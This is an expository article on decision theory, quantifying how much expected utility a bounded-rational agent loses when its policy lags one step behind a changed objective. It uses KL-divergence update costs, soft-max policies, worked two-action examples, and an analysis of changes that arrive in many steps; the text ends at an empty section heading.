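# How much expected utility is lost when a policy lags behind a changed objective

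## What does it mean for a policy to lag behind a changed objective?

In decision theory, a policy lags behind an objective when an agent still chooses actions in a way that suited an earlier objective better than the present one. During the lag, the agent gains less than it could. The loss depends on the size of the change, how sharply the agent's choices can follow it, and whether it happens all at once or gradually. Most of the mathematics goes back to Grau-Moya and Braun's *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (2013), which borrows its tools from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that cannot settle because outside forces change them too fast.

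Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, give the example of a dart player who puts on prism glasses for the first time. The glasses bend the light, so the board appears to one side of its true position. The player throws as before and misses. After long practice with the glasses on, the player's aim is again as accurate as their ability allows.

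In their simplest model, the agent takes one action per step and relearns in a single step. At time 1 the objective switches from U₀ to U₁, but the agent has not noticed yet and draws one more action from its old policy, p₀. Then it notices, works out the best policy it can manage for U₁, and follows that policy, p₁, from time 2 on.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | U₀ | U₁ | U₁ |
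| Policy the agent acts on | p₀ | p₀ | p₁ |

The lag here is one step long, and the whole loss falls at time 1.

### Actions, utilities and policies

At each step, the agent chooses an action x from a finite set. The utility function U(x), or objective, gives the value of each action to the agent. If an action can lead to several outcomes, U(x) is the average of their values, weighted by probability. A policy p(x) is a probability distribution over the actions. Its expected utility, Σ p(x)U(x), is the average utility the agent gets when it draws its action from p.

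In classical decision theory, a rational agent takes the policy with the highest expected utility. It never needs to randomise because, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so some policy that always takes the same action does at least as well as any mixture. When the objective changes, the classical agent switches immediately to the new best action, with no penalty for how far that is from what it was doing before.

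### Why changing a policy has a cost

Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they have to weigh the benefit of better behaviour against the time and computation needed to find it. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that would die before finding the best escape route if it compared them all before running.

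To quantify that cost, Ortega and Braun consider an agent that narrows a set of possibilities down to a smaller one. They require the cost to depend only on q, the probability of the smaller set beforehand, and to rise as q falls. The total cost must also be the same whether the agent narrows the set in one stage or two. Since probabilities multiply across stages while costs add, the cost has to be −(1/β) log q, where β is a constant.

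Ortega and colleagues interpret the formula as describing a random search. Suppose the agent draws options at random, with the probabilities its old policy gives them, until it finds an acceptable one. If a fraction q of the draws is acceptable, the search takes 1/q draws on average, and the penalty is 1/β times the logarithm of that number. A search that takes eight draws on average therefore has three times the penalty of one that takes two.

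For a change of policy, the same reasoning leads to a penalty proportional to the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the new policy p from the old policy p₀:

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

This is the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one, averaged over the actions that the new policy would choose. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. It is not symmetric. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) gives a divergence of 0.37 in natural logarithms, and moving back gives 0.51. The divergence is infinite if p uses an action that p₀ never takes, so an agent penalized by this divergence can never adopt such an action.

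Ortega and Braun argue that the agent need not reason about its limits. It searches until its resources run out, and the trade-off between utility and thinking is an observer's description of what it ends up doing. This is their answer to an old worry about models of this kind, which is that optimising utility minus a penalty for thinking seems harder than optimising utility alone, and solving the harder problem takes thinking too, and so on without end.

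A paper by Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun includes a procedure that works this way. The agent draws a candidate action from its old policy and compares the gain it offers with a target T. It always accepts a candidate that reaches the target, and accepts any other with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the shortfall grows. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. Provided T is at least as high as the best gain on offer, the accepted actions follow the optimal limited policy exactly, and the agent never has to survey all its options. Setting T too high only makes the search longer. The agent does need some idea of how good the best option could be, but this is much less demanding than finding that option.

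Sticking with one policy can be sensible for a limited agent. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, simulate an agent that alternates between two equally likely tasks. Each task has an action that scores 1 there and 0 in the other task, and a compromise action scores 0.7 in both. The parameter β sets how much weight utility gets relative to information processing. When β is 100, the agent switches to the right specialist action each time. When β is 1, it takes the compromise in both tasks, because the 0.3 gained by switching doesn't justify the extra processing.

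How well this describes real agents is partly an empirical question. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* reports evidence that people give up some reward to keep their policies simple, although most subjects deviated from the optimal trade-off. The form of the cost is also an open question. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, studies a family of divergences that includes KL and finds that different divergences lead to different policies on the same task. Someone who doubts the axioms behind the logarithm can still accept the trade-off, but the lag model's exponential formulas depend on the KL cost.

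### The best policy at a given precision

Write ΔU(x) = U₁(x) − U₀(x) for the change in the value of action x. Grau-Moya and Braun score every candidate policy p by

ΔF[p] = Σ p(x)ΔU(x) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

The sum is the expected change in utility if the agent acts on p. The other term is the penalty for moving from p₀ to p, which equals the divergence of p from p₀ divided by the agent's precision, β. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) carries a penalty of about 3.7 units of utility at β = 0.1 and about 0.04 at β = 10.

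The best policy for an agent of precision β is the one that makes ΔF[p] as large as possible. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) contains the derivation for a finite set of actions and an old policy that gives each of them some probability. Expected utility is linear in p and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so ΔF[p] has exactly one maximum. To find it, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

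ΔU(x) − (1/β) ( log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ] + 1 ) − λ = 0

Solving for p(x) gives p₀(x) exp(βΔU(x)) times a factor that is the same for every action. The sum-to-one condition then settles that factor:

p₁(x) = p₀(x) exp(βΔU(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βΔU(x))

This is the soft-max policy. The agent starts from its old probabilities p₀, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with β times the action's gain, and rescales. When p₀ is uniform, this is the familiar soft-max rule from reinforcement learning.

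Putting p₁ back into ΔF[p] makes the expected-utility terms cancel and leaves

ΔF = (1/β) log Z

This is the free energy difference, which is the most an agent of precision β can gain from the change in utility after subtracting the penalty for changing its policy. The name comes from physics, where energy corresponds to negative utility, so the sign is reversed.

At low precision, as β goes to 0, the penalty for moving away from p₀ becomes too large for any move to be worthwhile. The soft-max policy returns to p₀, and ΔF falls to Σ p₀(x)ΔU(x), the expected change in utility under the old policy. Such an agent cannot adapt, so it loses nothing by lagging. As β goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes. If p₀ stays fixed, all the probability moves to the action with the largest ΔU, and ΔF rises to that value.

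The action whose utility rose most need not be the best action under U₁, since it may have started far behind. But in the lag model, the old policy p₀ is normally also a soft-max policy, fitted to U₀ at the same precision β. If the agent favored no action before it had U₀, p₀(x) is proportional to exp(βU₀(x)). Multiplying by exp(βΔU(x)) gives exp(βU₁(x)), so the new policy no longer depends on U₀. A very precise agent of this kind therefore ends up choosing the best action under U₁.

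Precision can also be read as effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, compare the soft-max policy with an agent that draws β options at random and keeps the best. They prove that the difference between the two shrinks exponentially as β grows. This result is limited because both rules almost always choose the best option when β is large, and the bound can be too loose to be informative when β is small. Higher precision therefore roughly means more search, though a precision of 5 does not literally mean five draws.

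Adding the same constant to the utility of every action does not change the soft-max policy. *Jarzyski's equality and Crooks' fluctuation theorem for general Markov chains* (Hack, Gottwald and Braun, 2022) shows, in terms of energies, that such constants also cancel out of the dissipated utility. This is the measure of loss, defined as ΔF minus what the lagging agent actually gains. The scale of the utilities does matter, because doubling every utility has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

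### What the basic model takes for granted

Grau-Moya and colleagues assume that the utility function changes for external reasons and that the agent cannot influence the change. The agent does not know how its utility will change, so it can do no better than optimise for its current utility function. It starts with the best policy for the old objective at its precision β, which stays constant. When it updates, it moves all the way to p₁, one step late. They call this last assumption idealised, and many learners need several steps to catch up.

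It also matters whether the agent adapts before or after it acts. A chess player who sees a new position can think before moving, so their policy has at least begun to adapt when they act. Grau-Moya and colleagues treat that case separately and count the thinking as an adaptation cost. The lagging agent acts first and adapts afterwards, so it incurs no adaptation cost at time 1.

Grau-Moya and colleagues ask why an agent should adapt at all once it has already acted. If the next objective is unrelated to the present one, a policy fitted to the present one is no better a preparation than any other. They answer that updating is worthwhile when the change in each step is small, or when changes accumulate, so that today's objective is a fair guide to tomorrow's. The equations hold for changes of any kind, but updating is only wise if the new objective lasts, at least roughly, beyond the step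 in which it arrived.

### Changed surroundings and changed goals

The formulas in both lag papers represent the environment only as a utility function that switches from U₀ to U₁, although both titles contain the phrase "changing environments". The reason for the switch doesn't affect ΔU. The dart player wants the same thing with the glasses on as without them, but needs a different throw to get it. Someone who comes to care about something new is mathematically in the same position, since some actions are now worth more to that person and others less.

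*The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) found that habitual popcorn eaters at a cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, and that their hunger made little difference to how they ate. The food's staleness and the eater's hunger both affect what another mouthful is worth, but the habit barely responded to either. The study was about habit and did not use utility functions, so it illustrates a lagging policy but does not test the model.

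When the model is extended to changed goals, the loss must be measured by the new goals, as in Grau-Moya and Braun's calculation. By the old goals, the old policy is still the best one the agent has. The change must also come from outside, meaning that the agent's own actions do not cause it. The basic model would not describe an agent that set out to revise its own goals, because that agent could see the change coming.

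### Two actions and one change

Grau-Moya and Braun's test case is small enough to work by hand. The agent has two actions, a and b, and starts with the policy p₀ = (0.5, 0.5), choosing each action with equal probability. The objective then changes by ΔU = (−2, 5), so a is worth 2 units less than before and b is worth 5 more.

Ortega and Braun note in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* that a uniform starting policy means the agent has no initial preferences. U₀ is therefore the same for both actions, and a coin toss is the right policy for it at every precision. Because U₀ is the same for both, b, the action with the larger gain, is better under the new objective. At time 1 the agent still tosses a coin, whatever its β. From time 2 on it favours b, and β determines how strongly.

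## How much is lost when the whole change comes at once?

In the example, the lagging agent's coin toss at time 1 brings it an average of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 units. It is better off than before but has still lost something, because it would have gained more by updating its policy before it acted.

### The one-step loss

The derivation by Grau-Moya and Braun is short. A lagging agent draws its action from p₀, so its average gain is

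Σ p₀(x)ΔU(x)

It has no updating cost to subtract, and the most it could have gained is ΔF, so its dissipated utility is

U_diss = ΔF − Σ p₀(x)ΔU(x)

The soft-max formula, p₁(x) = p₀(x) exp(βΔU(x)) / Z, turns this into a statement about policies. Take its logarithm and use the fact that log Z = βΔF. For every action,

ΔU(x) = ΔF + (1/β) log [ p₁(x) / p₀(x) ]

Now put this into the line before. ΔF is the same for every action, so its average under p₀ is just ΔF, and it cancels. What remains is

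U_diss = (1/β) Σ p₀(x) log [ p₀(x) / p₁(x) ] = D(p₀‖p₁) / β

The loss is the divergence of the old policy from the new one, divided by the agent's precision. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, which happens when the utility of every action changes by the same amount.

With β = 1 in the example, Z = 0.5 × (e⁻² + e⁵) ≈ 74.27, and ΔF is its logarithm, about 4.31. The dissipated utility is 4.31 − 1.5, or about 2.81. The divergence gives the same answer. The new policy chooses a with probability 0.00091, so D(p₀‖p₁) = 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.00091) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.99909) ≈ 2.81.

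This is an average over two different outcomes. The agent ends up 6.31 units below ΔF if the coin picks a, and 0.69 units above it if the coin picks b. The agent can exceed ΔF on a single draw because ΔF has a penalty subtracted that the lagging agent did not incur. Only the average gain is guaranteed not to exceed ΔF. The exponentials of the gains also obey an exact equality, which experimenters could test.

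### Why the old policy comes first

The order of the two policies matters a good deal, since D(p₁‖p₀) is only 0.69. A KL divergence is an average weighted by the first policy's probabilities. The agent incurs the loss while acting on p₀, so p₀ comes first.

Grau-Moya and colleagues give a more general result that makes the order of the arguments in the divergence easier to remember. If the agent gets as far as some policy p̃ before it acts, its net gain, after subtracting the penalty for getting there, falls short of ΔF by D(p̃‖p₁)/β. The policy the agent acts on goes first, and the best policy goes second. Grau Moya (2016) points out in his thesis, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*, that replacing p̃ with p₀ gives the one-step loss. An agent that shifted to (0.25, 0.75) before acting would lose 1.19 instead of 2.81.

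The divergence is large when the old policy often takes actions that the new one almost never takes. The same ΔU can therefore cause a small loss for one agent and a large loss for another. Suppose a used to be worth 3 units more than b. At β = 1, the agent would have been choosing a about 95% of the time and would lose 3.64 from the change. If b had instead been worth 3 units more, the agent would already have been choosing b about 95% of the time and would lose only 0.28.

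Vaikuntanathan and Jarzynski (2009), in *Dissipation and lag in irreversible processes*, study physical systems that cannot keep up with a change in outside conditions. They measure the lag by the divergence of the system's actual state from the equilibrium for the current conditions, with the two distributions in the same order as in the agent's case. They prove that the dissipated work is at least 1/β times this divergence. A system that partly relaxes during the change can dissipate more than this minimum. The one-step agent does not adapt at all before it acts, so for it the bound is an equality.

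The divergence also measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart. An observer could watch the agent's actions to find out whether it has updated yet. If it hasn't, each action multiplies the odds in favour of the old policy by a geometric average of about 17 at β = 1.

### Three ways to measure the loss

Dissipated utility is one reasonable measure. Others would leave out the penalty for updating or compare the agent with one that has no limits.

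| Measure | What the lagging agent is up against | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissipated utility | The updated policy, minus the cost of updating | 2.81 |
| Raw utility gap | The updated policy, with no cost | 3.49 |
| Shortfall from a perfect maximiser | Always choosing b | 3.5 |

The formula for ΔU(x) above links the first two rows. Averaged under p₁, it gives an expected gain of ΔF + D(p₁‖p₀)/β. Averaged under p₀, it gives ΔF − D(p₀‖p₁)/β. Subtracting one from the other gives

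raw utility gap = [ D(p₀‖p₁) + D(p₁‖p₀) ] / β

Dissipated utility is the raw gap minus the penalty for moving from p₀ to p₁, which the lagging agent avoided at time 1. In the example, the raw gap is 3.494 and the penalty is 0.686, so the dissipated utility is 2.808.

This identity compares changes in utility. If U₀ differs between actions, the gap in expected utility under U₁ also includes Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)]U₀(x), the change in expected U₀ when the agent switches from p₀ to p₁. In the example, U₀ is the same for both actions, so this term is zero.

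Dissipated utility is the right measure of what an agent of a given precision loses by acting before it has adapted. ΔF is also the total the agent would gain if the same change arrived in infinitely many small steps, so dissipated utility also measures how much the agent loses because the change is sudden.

The raw gap suits someone who depends on the agent's actions but doesn't have to do its thinking, such as the client of a slow adviser. It also suits an agent that will have to update sooner or later. Updating at time 2 instead of time 1 only postpones the 0.69 loss from updating, so over the two steps the agent loses the full 3.49 by being late.

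The shortfall from a perfect maximiser includes losses from both lateness and lack of precision. At β = 1, lack of precision adds almost nothing, because the updated agent is within 0.01 of perfect. At β = 0.1, updating would close only 1.18 units of the 3.5-unit shortfall, and the rest comes from the agent's low precision.

### How the loss depends on precision

In the example, the lagging agent gains 1.5 at every β. Everything else changes.

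| β | Gain of the lagging agent | ΔF | Dissipated utility | Raw utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.67 | 2.17 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.31 | 2.81 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.65 | 3.15 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.86 | 3.36 | 3.50 |

The dissipated utility goes to 0 as β goes to 0, and approaches 3.5, the shortfall from a perfect maximiser, as β grows. For small β, it is roughly β/2 times the variance of ΔU under the old policy. The variance here is 12.25, which predicts a loss of 0.61 at β = 0.1, close to the true 0.60. A lagging agent's loss at low precision therefore depends on how unevenly the change affects its actions, not on the average size of the change.

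The loss in the top row is smaller because the benchmark is lower, not because the agent performs better. The agent at β = 0.1 does exactly what the agent at β = 5 does and gains exactly as much, but it can barely adapt, so it could not have gained much more than 1.5 even if it had acted on time. Grau-Moya and Braun likewise attribute the rise of first-step dissipation with β to measuring inefficiency against ΔF. Dissipated utility is a poor way to rank agents of different precision, because a low figure may mean either that an agent adapts well or that it had little to lose.

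The steady rise with β also depends on the old policy being a coin toss. Normally, an agent's old policy becomes sharper as β increases. If the best action under U₀ is still best under U₁, an agent with a high β was already choosing it and loses almost nothing. If not, the loss approaches the difference in value, under U₁, between the new best action and the old one. For the agent that used to prefer a by 3 units, that difference is 4 units, which is more than the coin-tosser can lose.

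How the loss grows with the size of the change depends on what limits the agent. Grau Moya distinguishes agents with a fixed precision β from agents that can process only a fixed amount of information per step. Suppose the change in the example doubled, to (−4, 10). With β fixed at 1, the agent would lose 6.31. An agent with just enough capacity for the original update would reach the same new policy as before, which now corresponds to β = 0.5, and would lose 5.62, exactly twice the original loss. Grau Moya keeps precision fixed when studying change over time.

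### Does KL divergence measure the real cost of updating?

All of these figures except the shortfall from a perfect maximiser depend on using KL divergence to measure the computation needed to change a policy. Real computation may require a different measure. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, object that KL ignores how near two actions are. For someone deciding how many tokens to give away, a move from 20 to 21 can carry the same penalty as a move from 20 to 40. They also object that KL is asymmetric and can be infinite. They propose using the Wasserstein distance instead, which accounts for both how much probability moves and how far.

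Evans and colleagues used data from a game in which groups of four people decided, over 20 rounds, how many of 40 tokens to put into a common pool. Each token returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so a selfish player would give nothing. The vast majority of decisions changed a player's expected contribution by less than 5 tokens, and increases were about as common as decreases. This fits the idea that a policy takes more effort to change the further it moves. But people may change their minds gradually for reasons unrelated to the effort of thinking, and Evans and colleagues did not test whether a Wasserstein agent would predict the players' choices better than a KL agent. When they compared the measures, they also treated the average of a player's past contributions as the player's policy, and that average changes slowly by construction.

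Only the point about nearness is a problem for the one-step loss. The asymmetry is useful because taking the two policies in one order gives the loss, and reversing them gives the updating cost. The loss stays finite because, at finite β, the soft-max policy gives nonzero probability to every action the old policy uses.

With only two actions, nearness cannot matter, but the form of the penalty for updating still does. Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of probability it moves from a to b. Each unit moved gains 7, so if λ is below 7, the agent should move the half unit it has on a to b, and its loss from lagging is 3.5 − λ/2. If λ is above 7, it should stay where it is, and it loses nothing by lagging. As with KL, the loss falls from 3.5 to 0 as the penalty increases, but there is no soft-max policy or divergence formula in between.

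Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, take a more general approach. They require only that the measure of resources used increases whenever the agent shifts probability in a way that reduces its uncertainty relative to the policy it started from. Many measures meet this requirement, but only KL also gives the same total whether a decision is made in one stage or two. With a broad family of other measures, splitting the decision up can save resources. They see this as evidence that KL might describe the minimum resources any search would need, but they leave open when this would be true.

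They also prove that, for a soft-max agent, a higher β means a higher cost by every measure that meets their requirement, so the claim that more precise agents do more work doesn't depend on KL. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) similarly defends KL as a stand-in for any resource, because the use of any resource must grow with the information processed. This relationship ranks costs but doesn't determine their size. For example, finding one item among 1,000 can take 1,000 checks if the agent goes through them one by one, but only about ten if the list is sorted and each check rules out half of the remaining items.

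The sampling procedure that Grau-Moya and colleagues describe, in which the agent draws candidates from its old policy until it accepts one, has the same problem. It takes exp(βT)/Z draws on average, where T is the target. At β = 1 in the example, that is 2.0 draws with a target of 5 and 5.4 with a target of 6, although the KL penalty is the same. The average number of draws is also never less than the exponential of the KL divergence. If the agent is short of time, the real burden of sampling could grow much faster than the penalty.

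Grau-Moya and colleagues leave for future work how general such costs are and how they relate to the time and memory an algorithm needs. Ortega and Braun had also left the link to time and memory for future work in 2011.

For a given pair of policies, an error in the updating cost changes the dissipated utility by the same amount but doesn't affect the raw gap, which can be calculated from the utilities alone. If the true updating cost in the example were twice what KL implies, the dissipated utility would be 2.12 instead of 2.81. If updating were free, it would be 3.49. If the true cost led the agent to choose a different new policy, the raw gap would change as well.

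## How much is lost when the same change comes in many steps?

Suppose the change in the example arrives in four equal parts, so that at each step a loses 0.5 units of value and b gains 1.25. The agent still acts one step late, but it can now update between steps. At β = 1 its total loss falls from 2.81 to 0.50, even though it ends up with the same objective and policy as when the change came all at once.

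### The N-step model

Grau-Moya and Braun divide ΔU into N equal parts. At step t the objective is

U_t(x) = U₀(x) + (t/N) ΔU(x)

and the agent acts on p_{t−1}, its best policy for the objective one step earlier. Then it notices the latest increment and updates:

p_t(x) = p_{t−1}(x) exp(βΔU(x)/N) / Z_t

Here Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. The final objective, U_N, is the one that the one-step model called U₁.

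| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | U₀ | U₁ | U₂ | … | U_N |
| Policy the agent acts on | p₀ | p₀ | p₁ | … | p_{N−1} |

Each step is a small copy of the one-step problem, with ΔU/N in place of ΔU, so it has the same kind of loss. The total is

U_diss(N) = (1/β) Σ D(p_{t−1}‖p_t), summed from t = 1 to N

The exponential factors in the updates multiply, so after N updates the agent has multiplied its original probabilities by exp(βΔU), as it would after one abrupt change. The free energy differences of the steps also add up to the ΔF of the whole change, and only the loss depends on N.

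With four steps and β = 1, the example works out as follows.

| Step | Probability of b when the agent acts | Gain | Most it could have gained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.717 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.991 | 1.120 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 1.199 | 1.225 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 1.241 | 1.246 | 0.005 |

The agent is equally likely to choose either option only at step 1, when a quarter of the change is at stake. By step 2, it chooses b 85% of the time.

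### The loss as an area

A graph makes it easier to see why the loss shrinks. Let λ be the fraction of the change that has arrived so far, running from 0 to 1, and let p_λ be the agent's best policy at that point, which is proportional to p₀(x) exp(βλΔU(x)). The curve to plot is the expected value of the full ΔU under that policy:

g(λ) = Σ p_λ(x)ΔU(x)

When a fraction λ of the change has arrived, the free energy difference is (1/β) log Σ p₀(x) exp(βλΔU(x)). Its derivative with respect to λ is g(λ), so the area under g between 0 and 1 is ΔF. The slope of g is β times the variance of ΔU under p_λ, which can't be negative, so g never falls. In the example, g rises from 1.5 at λ = 0 to 3.96 at λ = 0.25, 4.79 at λ = 0.5 and 4.99 at λ = 1.

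At step t, the lagging agent acts on the policy for λ = (t−1)/N and gains 1/N times the height of the curve there, which is the area of a rectangle of width 1/N whose top left corner touches the curve. The agent's total gain is the area of all N rectangles, and its loss is the area between their tops and the curve. With one step, the only rectangle has height 1.5, while the curve climbs to 4.99. With more steps, the rectangles follow the curve more closely.

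The same picture appears in *All in the Exponential Family* (Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues, 2020), which estimates how probable a statistical model makes a set of data. The logarithm of that probability is the area under a rising curve, and a widely used lower bound is the area of a single left-hand rectangle. The paper proves that with any number of rectangles, the shortfall equals the sum of the KL divergences between neighbouring distributions. This sum is the agent's total loss multiplied by β.

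### How fast the loss shrinks

The areas that the rectangles miss all have width 1/N. Slide them sideways until they are stacked in one column, and they fit inside a rectangle of width 1/N and height g(1) − g(0). In the example, that height is the raw utility gap, so

U_diss(N) ≤ (raw utility gap) / N

This ceiling holds at every precision and for every ΔU. If U₀ differs between actions, the height is the gap in expected ΔU alone.

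When N is large, the curve is almost straight within each step, so each missed area is nearly a triangle and fills about half of its share of the column. The loss is therefore close to half the ceiling.

| N | Loss at β = 1 | Ceiling | Loss as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.81 | 3.49 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.0176 | 0.0349 | 50% |

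The share is above half in this example because the curve starts steep and then flattens, leaving more than a triangle above each rectangle. It would be below half if the curve steepened all the way, and exactly half at every N if the curve were a straight line. A linear spring gives a straight line because its extension is proportional to its load. *Finding and improving bounds of real functions by thermodynamic arguments* (2023) cites the result that the energy dissipated by loading such a spring in N equal steps is inversely proportional to N.

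The ceiling is useful for planning because it depends only on the first and last policies. In the example, it guarantees that 35 steps are enough to bring the loss under 0.1, although 19 would do.

Spacing the steps more cleverly could lower the loss further, but the loss would still shrink only as 1/N. In *Finite relaxation protocols with minimal dissipation*, Ansbacher, Hartle and colleagues (2026) minimise the same sum of divergences for a physical system whose intermediate stages they can choose freely, and their best loss is proportional to 1/N when N is large. *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference* (2013) finds that a physical process that changes a system's entropy needs on the order of 1/ε steps to reduce the loss to ε.

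Brekelmans and colleagues show that the part of the column the loss doesn't fill is the sum of the divergences taken in the opposite order, D(p_t‖p_{t−1}). Divided by β, these divergences are the agent's penalties for updating, so the loss from lagging and the total penalty add up to exactly the ceiling. In the example, the total penalty is 0.69 for one big update, 0.37 for four smaller ones and 0.017 for a hundred.

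A hundred small updates have a smaller total penalty than one large update because, for small changes, the KL penalty grows roughly with the square of the change. An update half the size has about a quarter of the penalty. The formula also has no fixed penalty for each update, though real agents may well have one, such as the time spent noticing the change or setting up the calculation. *More Stages Decrease Dissipation in Irreversible Step Processes* (Salamon, Andresen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about cells, where an extra step in a chemical pathway saves energy but may need an extra enzyme that takes substantial resources to maintain. With a fixed penalty per update, adding more steps would eventually stop being worthwhile.

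### Why a very precise agent loses almost only in the first step

Grau-Moya and Braun simulated the example with N = 4 and varied β. Recomputing the losses gives these figures:

| β | Loss in step 1 | Loss in steps 2 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

At β = 0.1, the agent hardly changes its policy and loses roughly the same small amount in every step. At β = 5, it chooses b half the time in step 1, like every other agent in the table. A quarter of the change is then enough to make it choose b 99.98% of the time, so it loses almost nothing in the later steps.

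As β grows without limit, the first-step loss approaches the ceiling of 3.5/4, or 0.875. The rule that the loss is about half the ceiling therefore holds only when the number of steps is large relative to the agent's precision. In the example, N must be large compared with 7β, where 7 is the difference between the two actions' changes in value. With ten steps, the loss is 53% of the ceiling at β = 1 but 66% at β = 5.

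Grau-Moya and Braun explain that the precise agent does well after step 1 because the utilities grow linearly, so the best action after one step is still the best after four. They warn that an agent with a high β could still lose a lot in other situations.

The original example also depends on the agent having no initial preference. If a is initially worth 3 units more than b instead, the agent should switch when 43% of the change has arrived, which happens during the second of the four steps. At β = 5, it loses almost nothing in step 1, 0.51 in step 2 and 0.12 in step 3. A precise agent loses most around the moment when its preference should reverse, which in the original example is the very start.

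### Is one more step always better?

Both lag papers state without proof that the loss never rises when the number of steps goes from N to N + 1. This is true in the running example but false in general.

Suppose an agent has β = 20 and ΔU = (0, 1), so only the second action changes in value. Before the change, the log-odds of the second action are −8, so the agent picks it about once in 3,000 choices. With β = 20, these log-odds correspond to a disadvantage of 8/20 = 0.4 units, so the agent should switch to the second action when 40% of the change has arrived.

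| N | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.084 |

Going from two steps to three raises the loss by about a quarter. With two steps, the agent updates at the halfway point, just after its preference should have reversed, and chooses the second action 88% of the time during the second half. With three steps, it first updates after a third of the change, slightly before its preference should reverse. It therefore chooses the second action only 21% of the time during the middle third, and loses 0.186 in that step.

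Subdividing the existing steps always reduces the loss. Salamon and colleagues call this the ladder theorem. Under this theorem, if a physical system settles into equilibrium after each step of a process, splitting any one step in two reduces the total dissipation, even if the other steps stay the same. Their published proof assumes small steps, though they report having since found one without that restriction.

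For the lagging agent, the area picture proves it for steps of any size. Take a step during which λ goes from s to u, and split it at r. Between r and u, the agent now acts on its policy for r instead of its policy for s, and so gains an extra

(u − r) [g(r) − g(s)]

This can't be negative, because g never falls. It is zero only if ΔU is the same for all the actions the agent might take.

Going from two equal steps to four keeps the update at the halfway point and adds two more, so the theorem applies. It doesn't cover going from two steps to three, which replaces the halfway update with updates at one third and two thirds. In the table, the halfway update happened to be a very good one. Six steps include every update from both the two-step and three-step schedules, so the loss is lower than with either.

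The claim in the lag papers holds for some shapes of curve. Bouthat (2022), in *Monotonicité de certaines sommes de Riemann*, gives the relevant theorem: if an increasing function is convex or concave, the total area of its left-hand rectangles grows with every additional equal step. Bennet and Jameson (2000), in *Monotonic averages of convex functions*, had already proved a similar result. The requirement that the function be monotonic is easy to overlook. *On the monotonicity of left and right Riemann sums* (2023) points out that another paper asserted the result for all convex or concave functions.

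With two actions, g is S-shaped. It curves upward while the agent still prefers the action that the change disfavors, and downward once it prefers the other. If the change never reverses the agent's preference, only one half of the S applies, and an extra step can't increase the loss. This is true of the running example, which starts exactly at the middle of the S.

A reversal halfway through the change is also harmless. Borwein, Borwein and Sims (2015), in *Monotonicity of Certain Riemann Sums*, prove a theorem for decreasing functions, and the theorem's mirror image covers this case. The two halves of the curve then balance, and the loss is exactly half the ceiling at every N. For two actions, trouble can arise only when the preference reverses away from the midpoint. This is not an unusual case, since lag matters most when a change makes the agent's old favourite the wrong choice.

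The loss still goes to zero as N grows, because it can't exceed the ceiling, which falls toward zero as steps are added. Doubling the number of steps always reduces the loss. An agent or planner who can place the steps freely does better with each added step, because the best arrangement of N + 1 steps is at least as good as the best arrangement of N steps with one of them split.

### Detours

For the ladder theorem, Salamon and colleagues also require the two halves of a divided step to point in roughly the same direction. The N-step model always meets this condition because the objective moves in a straight line from U₀ to U_N, but an objective that changed direction along the way might not.

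For the lagging agent, the condition has an exact form. Suppose the change comes in two parts, the second of which is ΔU₂, and the agent's policy goes from p to r to q. Expanding the logarithms gives

D(p‖q) − D(p‖r) − D(r‖q) = β Σ [r(x) − p(x)] ΔU₂(x)

The left side is β times the loss avoided by stopping at r. Stopping there therefore helps if the first update leaves the agent better placed for the second part of the change than it was before.

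Suppose a first rises by 3 units and then falls by 5, while b stays put and then rises by 5. The total change is still (−2, 5). At β = 1, the agent's first update moves it towards a just before a falls. It loses 0.86 in the first step and 6.48 in the second, for a total of 7.33 (the parts are rounded), compared with 2.81 if the whole change had come at once. The agent would have done better to ignore the first change.

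### What the total counts

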